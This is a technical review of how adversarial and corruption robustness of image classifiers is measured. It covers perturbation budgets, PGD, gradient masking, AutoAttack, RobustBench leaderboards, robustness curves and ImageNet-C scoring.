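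A smaller training budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Networks trained at a budget of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance-based examples of size 0.3 and above, and even training at budgets below 0.1 had some effect. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the dataset is too uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps pick out the 8s in MNIST and hardly changes under l_inf noise, so a network can score well on the benchmark by relying on it, even though it should have little bearing on whether a digit is an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets were still worse than the undefended one.

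There is also a general argument that no single budget can be right for all images. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives image x a new label. A budget above ε*(x) rewards a model for ignoring a change that alters the label, while a budget below it leaves out larger changes that leave the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. An l_2 change of 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, even though random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A perfect distance measure would fix this, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by looking up its nearest labeled neighbor.

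For photographs, their evidence concerns budgets well above the standard ones, so it does not show that 8/255 is too large. They cite work in which an l_inf change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, they criticize defenses trained at 32/255 because changes of that size can turn one class into another.

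### People and the hardest CIFAR-10 images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) provides the most relevant evidence on CIFAR-10. The researchers fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount and quality of training data, and computing power. They used these formulas to train a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous record. The formulas also predicted a limit on robust accuracy below 100%, however large the model. To find out why, the researchers showed people the attacked images that the network misclassified, and people misclassified many of them too. The researchers call such images invalid and argue for a new attack that takes validity into account.

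This is a serious objection to the claim that every image within the budget keeps its label, but it is easy to overstate. People saw only images that the best network had misclassified, so their error rate doesn't measure how often people misread attacked images in general. The photographs are also tiny, and some are hard to recognize even unaltered. Finally, Tramèr and colleagues count a label as changed only when the image clearly shows something else, not when people simply cannot identify it.

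The objection becomes more important as models improve. An attack on a weak network can succeed with a pattern that means nothing to a person. If a network ignores such patterns, the attack has to change what the image shows, so a larger share of the remaining failures involves invalid images. A budget of 8/255 may therefore have been harmless in 2017, when the best network kept 46% accuracy, but have distorted the scores by 2024. If so, no model should close all of the 26-point gap to a perfect score. A leaderboard score alone cannot show how much of the gap should remain, because AutoAttack does not check whether a person would still give the original label.

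### Are the attacks too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong because they are easy to detect. Whether an attack is detectable is a separate issue from whether it changes the image's true label, since a person may notice that someone has tampered with a photograph of a frog and still see a frog.

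The objection matters for systems that can refuse an input, because an attacker must then avoid detection as well as cause an error, and large perturbations may be useless. It matters less for Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, where classifiers must label every image and get no credit for refusing. If the frog is still recognizable, a good classifier should label it correctly.

A high detection rate for AutoAttack's images also only measures detection of an attacker who does not try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods. Showing that detection makes 8/255 irrelevant would require a test in which the attacker knows both the detector and the classifier and attacks them together. The attacker also does not have to use the whole budget. A perturbation of 3/255 that fools the model also counts as a failure at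 8/255, and it may be much harder to spot.

### What image size does to a budget

The usual budget of 4/255 on ImageNet is half the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in l_inf, but it allows a larger change in l_2 because an ImageNet image at the usual size has 49 times as many values. If an attacker changes every value by the full amount, the l_2 size of the change is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. In the linear model described earlier, the effect of an l_inf change on the score grows with the number of values, which suggests why this difference matters.

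To compare budgets across sizes, imagine enlarging an image and its perturbation together by replacing each pixel with a block of k by k identical pixels. The picture looks the same, only larger. The largest change to any value stays the same, so the l_inf size does too. There are k² times as many changed values, so the l_1 size grows by a factor of k² and the l_2 size by a factor of k. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 means k = 7:

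| Norm | CIFAR-10 budget | Same visible change at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| l_2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| l_1 | 12 | 588 |

By this measure, the l_1 budget of 20 that Shirian and colleagues used on ImageNet is about a thirtieth of the CIFAR-10 budget, even though 20 is the larger number. Attacks within that budget still fooled an ImageNet network on most images.

Image size varies among the models on an ImageNet leaderboard, but Croce and colleagues keep the budget at 4/255 for all of them because an l_inf budget limits each pixel value separately. They treat input size as a design choice, like the architecture, and acknowledge that the attacker's options are then not fully comparable between models. An attacker can add finer patterns to larger inputs.

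A fixed l_2 or l_1 budget would be easier to exploit than a fixed l_inf budget. Suppose a model takes images at twice the usual width and height and starts by averaging each block of four pixels. The averaging at least halves the l_2 size of any perturbation and cuts its l_1 size to at most a quarter, so the model would look more robust without being any better at recognizing objects. The l_inf size can stay the same, because the attacker can shift all four pixels by the full budget in the same direction.

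### Budgets in different norms are not equally hard

This history gives no reason to expect the l_inf, l_2 and l_1 budgets to be equally difficult. When Croce and colleagues published their benchmark, the best CIFAR-10 model in l_inf had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at 8/255, and the best in l_2 had 82.32% at 0.5. The l_2 model also had slightly higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network, 95.74% against 94.78%. A larger l_2 budget would have lowered the l_2 score, so these results don't show that l_2 robustness is easier in general.

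The choice of budgets can determine which norm looks like a model's weak point. The table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks with the same basic architecture (an 18-layer ResNet), each trained to resist all three norms.

| Budgets (l_inf, l_2, l_1) | Source | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.5, 12 | Maini and colleagues | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
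| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Jin and colleagues | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Jin and colleagues | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The lowest single-norm score is for l_inf in the first row, l_1 in the second and l_2 in the third, even though all three rows use the same l_1 budget. The training methods and attacks differ between the two papers, so small differences mean little. But in each row the combined score is within about a point of the lowest single-norm score. In the second row the two are equal, so the l_inf and l_2 attacks could be left out without changing the combined score.

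One remedy would be to choose budgets at which models trained for a single norm do about equally well. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 budgets come fairly close. Their network trained only on l_inf perturbations kept 71.0% accuracy at 4/255, and the one trained only on l_1 perturbations kept 66.2% at 2000/255. However, budgets chosen this way would depend on current training methods, and a better method for one norm would upset the balance. This approach would also not ensure that images keep their labels. Scionis and colleagues call the choice of one budget arbitrary even within a single norm, because the ranking of models changes when the budget does.

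## How a threat model becomes a measured number

A published robust accuracy is normally an upper bound on the true value, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack. Two teams can therefore report different numbers for the same network and threat model.

### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluations rely on PGD or a refinement of it. For an l_inf budget ε and a step size α, the attack works like this:

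1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip every value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

As a formula,

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k)) ),

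where x_k is the image after k steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and P is the clipping in step 4. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after four steps and stays there. Other values may reverse direction, because the attack recomputes the gradient at every new point. The fast gradient sign method, with its single step, cannot correct itself in this way.

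The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and grows as p falls.

PGD moves in directions that increase the loss, so it could stop at a point where no small step helps even though a much more damaging perturbation exists elsewhere. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The conjecture was badly wrong for many other defenses but roughly right for their own networks, where AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on MNIST and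 3.0 on CIFAR-10.

### Gradient masking

A network can have useless gradients without being robust, which researchers call gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the example of a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. An improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, which makes the network look almost perfectly robust. Other attacks with the same budget lowered it to about 40%.

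The problem was the size of the network's output scores. A classifier gives each label i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^{z_i} / (e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + …).

If a classifier gives three labels scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the first label is correct, that label's probability is 0.94 and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which label scores highest on any image, so the classifier gives the same answers and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the correct label now differs from 1 by only about 10^-130, so a computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Atzmon and colleagues' network had a gradient with almost every entry equal to zero, and dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

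Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. They call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being the usual word for the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − largest score of any other label) / (largest score − third-largest score),

where z_y is the score of the true label. For scores of 5, 2 and 1 this is −3/4, and for 500, 200 and 100 it is still −3/4. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier gets the image wrong.

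They also blame PGD's fixed step size, because the best value differs from network to network. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the l_inf ball, and shortens them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

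The attack's loss mattered more than its step size. Across 43 networks trained for l_inf robustness, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that a team cannot make its defense look good by tuning the attack badly. The table shows what each attack does and how accurate two CIFAR-10 networks remained under it, with an l_inf budget of 0.031. The k-winners network, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

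| Attack | How it searches | Atzmon's network | k-winners network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the budget | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Aims at nine wrong labels in turn | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 47.99% | 20.44% |
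| All four | | 40.22% | 18.50% |

No single attack is safe to rely on. FAB was the strongest on Atzmon's network but did not fool the k-winners network on any image. Square Attack was the strongest on the k-winners network because it needs only the network's output scores, not gradients. The four attacks together also did better than the best one alone, since different attacks succeed on different images. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four. It was never more than about 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

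AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as a failure once any attack breaks it, so attacking it again cannot change the score. In an example run that Croce and colleagues published with their software, a network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of the 46. APGD with DLR then broke one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of 50, or 52%. Skipping the broken images saves a lot of time on weak models. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with an l_inf budget of 8/255, it used 192 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) on a model that ended with 0% accuracy and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%.

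In their first large test, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. Most of these papers had used PGD or a weaker attack to test their defenses. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

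### RobustBench's restrictions

A fixed set of attacks can only produce fair rankings if it works about equally well on every model. Croce and colleagues therefore only accept models on their leaderboard that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. This excludes models that round pixel values to a few levels before classifying them. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded image as it was, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients, but has to find a suitable function for each defense.
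- The model gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. This excludes models that add random noise or choose some of their components at random.
- The model does not run an optimization loop while classifying. This excludes defenses that solve a new optimization problem for every input, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

Randomized models also don't quite fit the definition of robust accuracy, because they may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to such models by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and tested nine of them. For seven, accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure, in one case from 52.8% to 26.3%. Even this kind of averaging sometimes fails, so Croce and colleagues left randomized models out.

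The restrictions exclude some good models from the leaderboard as well as bad ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomization can improve robustness and that some randomized defenses come with proofs. They plan to lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. Until then, a high rank means that a model is among the most robust of those that AutoAttack can test well.

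Even for accepted models, AutoAttack sometimes gives too high a score. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other attack. As of April 2026, RobustBench listed these large differences on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with approximate gradients |
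| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | Perturbations computed on the network it was built from |
| k-winners (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD |

MeanSparse would be first by its AutoAttack score, the 75.28% that Bunzel used, but second by its best known score. The Neural ODE result is worse. The network it was built from has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so AutoAttack showed a gain of almost five points for the new defense when its robust accuracy had in fact fallen by more than two.

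The two columns are equal for most other entries. This may mean that AutoAttack was accurate, or only that nobody has tried anything stronger.

### The current leaders

The network with 66.56% also led the CIFAR-10 l_inf leaderboard in Croce and colleagues' 2021 paper. By April 2026 it was in eleventh place.

| Leaderboard | Leader in 2021 | Leader in spring 2026 | Clean accuracy of the 2026 leader |
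|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_inf, 8/255 | 66.56% | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 82.32% | 84.97% | 95.54% |

The l_inf leader comes from the 2024 scaling-law study, which used 300 million synthetic images in training. The l_2 figure comes from Croce and colleagues' public collection of models, which omits a few leaderboard entries. Wang et al. (2023) trained the l_2 network in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, also using generated images and no external datasets. On ImageNet, the collection's best model has 59.68% robust accuracy at an l_inf budget of 4/255 and 78.62% clean accuracy.

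The l_inf record rose by about seven points between 2021 and 2024. The newest models in the April 2026 top ten date from 2024. This may be because progress has slowed, because researchers have moved on to other problems, or because the remaining errors include many images that people can't recognize either.

### Curves instead of single budgets

All of these scores are measured at one budget. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget, starting with clean accuracy at a budget of zero. When the curves of two models cross, which model is better depends on the budget.

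*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu et al.) reported an early case in which the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks depended on the attack budget. The network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of the network's answers, was more accurate at an l_inf budget of 0.05. The network trained with ordinary PGD training was more accurate at 0.15. The paper concluded that researchers should report curves of accuracy against budget. However, 0.15 is about 38/255, which is large enough to change the true label of some images, so the ranking at that budget may be weak evidence of which network is better.

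Curves also help catch broken attacks. At an l_inf budget of 0.5, an attack can turn every image plain gray, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be 10% or lower. If the curve is still at 60% there, the attack has failed.

PGD and AutoAttack must be rerun for each budget on the curve. A minimum-norm attack avoids this by searching for the smallest change that causes an error, much as Szegedy and colleagues' original attack did for a chosen wrong label. A modern version keeps a radius for each image, shrinking it toward the smallest successful change so far when it finds an error and expanding it otherwise. This gives each image a distance d(x). If d(x) is 0.04, the image counts as robust at every budget below 0.04 and as a failure at 0.04 and above. A better attack might find a smaller distance, so the curve is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

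*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) used such curves to compare the attacks themselves. Its AttackBench project ran 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same query limit for each. For every network, it combined the best results of all the attacks into one curve, the lowest the pool could produce. It then scored each attack by how close its curve came to the combined one, with 100% meaning that the two were the same.

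The results depended heavily on the software. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality score of 90.9% in one public library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed or handled labels incorrectly. A team that used the weaker version of APGD could accurately report that its model withstood a standard attack and still greatly overstate the model's robustness.

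### Ranking models by their whole curve

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing fixed-budget leaderboards with a ranking based on the whole curve. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models on 1,000 images each, under the l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_inf norms.

A program built a set of minimum-norm attacks for each norm by repeatedly adding whichever attack, restart or extra search time improved the results most per query, until it reached a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. It made these choices using 17 of the 30 models, and the resulting sets worked almost equally well on the other 13.

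The ranking of models changed when AutoAttack ran at ten different budgets. Under l_2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks. Under l_inf, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

These numbers are less dramatic than they sound. At the standard l_2 budget of 0.5, eight of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 62.2% and 68.2%, so a change of a few points could move a model past several others. Testing on 1,000 images gives each score a random error of about 1.5 points. Most of the models were also not trained for l_2 attacks and would not normally appear on an l_2 leaderboard.

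To get one ranking, Scionis and colleagues use the area under each model's curve. If the curve continues until every image has failed, this area is simply the average of the distances d(x), with 0 for images that the model gets wrong from the start. They compare it with a "defense frontier", an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the pool:

Defense Optimality Index = area under the model's curve / area under the frontier's curve.

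Here is an example with four images and two models. Each entry is the smallest l_inf change that causes an error.

| | Model A | Model B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Image 3 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| Image 4 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.06 |
| Average (area) | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Index | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) | 50% | 75% | 75% |

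Model B is better at the standard budget, but model A has the higher index because its fourth image withstands such large changes.

The same thing happens with real models. At an l_2 budget of 0.5, Maini and colleagues' network, trained on three norms, kept 58.9% accuracy, while a network trained only on l_inf attacks kept 70.3%. Yet the network trained on three norms had a slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%. Under l_inf, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest index (87.7%) was about a point less accurate at 8/255 than two models with indices just under 84%. The same model ranked 16th under l_2.

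The choice of method may matter less for models trained for the norm in question. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained for l_2 robustness. The index ranks them in the same order as their accuracy at 0.5, except for two that were practically tied at 73.4% and 73.3%.

### What the index leaves open

The index depends on the pool of models. If someone adds a model that is unusually robust on a few images, the frontier rises and every other model's index falls. Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed pool for this reason. But every model's score is divided by the same number, so a new model cannot change the order of the old ones. The dependence on the pool matters mainly to anyone who reads 80% as an absolute level of robustness or compares indices across norms or datasets.

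More seriously, the index gives equal weight to every budget, including those too large to preserve the true label. In the example, model A wins because its prediction on one image stays correct under changes of up to 0.06, about twice the standard budget. If changes that large can turn a frog into something else, model A should get no credit for keeping the same prediction. Capping each distance at the largest budget thought to be safe would be easy, but someone would have to choose that budget, and the index was supposed to avoid that choice. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose, which the index does not show.

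The attacks also don't always beat AutoAttack. At the standard budgets, the 12,000-query sets matched or beat it in 62 of 90 combinations of model and norm. They were strongest under l_2, matching or beating it for 29 of the 30 models. One ImageNet model's l_2 accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. But under l_inf, which most leaderboard entries use, they matched or beat AutoAttack for only 13 of the 30 models. On the 13 models held out for testing, l_inf accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack. This small gap is some evidence that the l_inf leaderboard scores are close to what today's gradient-based attacks can achieve.

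All of the attacks in the new sets use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot properly test defenses that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. On the k-winners network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced it only to 32.34%. A curve drawn only with gradient-based attacks could be too high in the same way at every budget, and the error would not show in its smooth shape.

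## Common corruptions as a threat model without an attacker

Without an attacker, a benchmark does not need to search for the worst change to each image. It can fix a few dozen corrupted versions of every test image in advance, so researchers can compute a model's average accuracy on them exactly. Choosing the versions is the hard part, because a short list has to represent all the noise, blur and bad weather that can affect a camera's images.

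### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created the standard list of common corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that imitate 15 types of corruption and ran each one on the ImageNet validation images at five severities. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of every image.

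| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation (stretching small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Many of the programs add random detail. The fog program, for example, generates a different cloud of fog for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the corrupted images, so every model can be tested on the same images. They also published CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruption types and five severities to the CIFAR-10 test images.

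Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the corrupted images only for testing. They discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and ask researchers who do so to disclose it, because they want to measure how well a classifier copes with corruptions that are new to it, as people cope with a new photo filter. Researchers may train on other data and other distortions, such as uniform noise. For tuning a method, the benchmark includes four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

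It is easy to train on the test corruptions by accident. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAugment, a published recipe for altering training images, without knowing that its default settings change brightness and contrast, which are two of the test corruptions. They therefore warned against comparing their CIFAR-10 corruption results with those in other papers.

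Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. ImageNet-C instead weights its fifteen corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as low light, although low light is far more common for most cameras.

### Why equal severities are not equally hard

A severity level is a setting of the program that generates one type of corruption, and each program has its own scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their levels as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing" and give no rule for matching them across types. The newer *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) has the same problem. Its middle level is an opacity of 0.6 for fog and a standard deviation of 0.06 for Gaussian noise, and no formula converts one into the other.

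Some corruption types are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 81.9% of the foggy images and 88.6% of those with Gaussian noise, but only 56.5% of those with changed brightness. For ResNet-50, a later network, the published ratios imply errors of about 54% under fog and 71% under noise. The gap between fog and noise is about 7 points for AlexNet and 17 for ResNet-50, so no choice of severity levels could make fog and noise equally hard for both networks. "Severity 3" ranks a corruption only against milder and stronger versions of the same type, so it means little unless the type is also named.

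### Turning 75 error rates into one score

The simplest summary is the average error over all 75 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead adjust for difficulty by dividing by AlexNet's errors. Let E_{s,c} be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (E^AlexNet_{1,c} + … + E^AlexNet_{5,c}),

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

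The two summaries can rank models differently. The example below uses AlexNet's real errors on two corruptions and two invented models.

| | Error, noise | Error, brightness | Average error | CE, noise | CE, brightness | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 60% | 40% | **50%** | 67.7% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Model B | 72% | 30% | 51% | 81.3% | 53.1% | **67.2%** |

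Model A has the lower average error, but model B has the lower mCE because it is better on brightness. AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness than on noise, so each point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much (88.6/56.5).

The choice of baseline can decide how mCE ranks models, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, and any baseline does put the errors on a common scale. With a baseline that is always wrong, mCE equals the average error and model A wins. Rankings by average error and by mCE with the AlexNet baseline should usually agree, since AlexNet's error is between 72% and 92% on 12 of the 15 corruption types. The other three (brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transformation) count for more in mCE with that baseline.

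A fixed reference lets readers compare papers from different years, as long as the papers use the same AlexNet figures. It also makes every later score depend on the weaknesses of a network from 2012. Croce and colleagues avoid this by reporting plain average accuracy on their leaderboard. In their public collection of ImageNet models, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 39.48% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and the best model has 67.55%. All the entries date from 2022 or earlier.

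A low mCE may simply reflect high clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which measures how much a model loses compared with its own clean error:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E^AlexNet_{s,c} − E^AlexNet_clean).

The relative mCE is the average of the relative errors over the 15 corruption types. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%, and AlexNet's rises 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of these increases gives ResNet-50 a relative error of 104%. Over all 15 types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more from clean to corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

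The relative score also has flaws. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under any corruption, so its relative mCE would be about zero. The score is also distorted when its denominator, AlexNet's loss, is small. AlexNet loses only 17 points to JPEG compression, so SqueezeNet, a small network that loses about 40, gets a relative error of 229% on that corruption. The two scores are more informative together. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, improved on ResNet-50 in both, with an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

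### Small processing choices matter

Two teams can start from the same fixed images and still test a model on different pixels if they preprocess them differently. Until May 2022, Croce and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-C image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 by 224. This is common for ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the ImageNet-C images already measured 224 by 224, so the crop removed almost a quarter of each picture. The resizing may also have smoothed some of the noise. When they stopped resizing and cropping the images, the top two models on the leaderboard swapped places.

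Compression can have a similar effect. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) applied the corruptions in memory instead, and they warn in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this can change results, especially for corruptions that affect fine detail. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two models therefore means little unless both were tested on exactly the same files.

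### Overlap among the fifteen types

Fifteen corruption types cover less variety if robustness to one brings robustness to another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this by training three copies of a network: one on clean images, one partly on images with corruption 1, and one partly on images with corruption 2. They then computed how much of its clean accuracy each network kept, as a share, under each corruption.

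Suppose the clean network keeps 40% of its accuracy under blur. Training on blur raises this to 80%, and training on noise raises it to 50%. Noise training therefore achieves a quarter of the possible gain (10 points out of 40). If blur training achieves half of the possible gain under noise, the overlap score is the average of the two fractions, 0.375. A score of 1 means complete overlap. Laugros and colleagues set negative scores to 0.

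One comparison of all the ImageNet-C corruption types used thirty networks trained on a tenth of the ImageNet classes. The three noises overlapped strongly, and the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped substantially. Two architectures gave very similar results. Noise, blur and pixelation make up eight of the 15 types, so a method that protects texture can gain a lot on the benchmark without helping much against anything else.

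To check this, Laugros and colleagues tested four published ResNet-50 networks whose training included altered images. They also looked for corruptions that don't overlap with any ImageNet-C type and found two. One paints over the edges of the image, and the other covers a random square. The table shows corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

| Training | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven types | Painted edges | Covered square |
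|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized images added | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix (mixes simple transforms) | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT (noise chosen to be hard) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment (images altered by a network) | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four improved more on the first group than on the second. Three did worse than the ordinary network on both new corruptions. DeepAugment did best on ImageNet-C and worst on the covered square.

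Laugros and colleagues call ImageNet-C unbalanced because they see no reason to value robustness to several kinds of blur above robustness to changes in lighting. Their measurements clearly show that the kinds of blur overlap, but whether this is a fault depends on how often each corruption occurs. If most of the corrupted images a system receives are blurred, a test with four kinds of blur may suit it well.

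### Poor transfer to new corruptions

Test corruptions may not be new to a network even if they were left out of training. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, which look similar to motion blur. The networks became much better at recognizing motion-blurred images, although no training image had motion blur.

To measure this similarity, they represented each change t by its average effect on a network's internal features:

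f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer. The distance between a training recipe and a corruption is then

min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖_2,

where a runs over a large sample of the recipe's changes and c over random versions of the corruption. The minimum matters because one close match among many training changes can be enough. In one experiment, a network still handled impulse noise well when only a tiny share of its altered training images contained it.

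Across 512 recipes on CIFAR-10, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions but weak for brightness.

To build the benchmark ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. The ten include checkerboard patterns, sparkles and warps. They chose the severities so that an ordinary network would have about the same average error as on ImageNet-C, but they did not match the difficulty of individual corruptions.

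| Training (ResNet-50) | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 / 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 / 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 / 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 / 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 / 9.4 |

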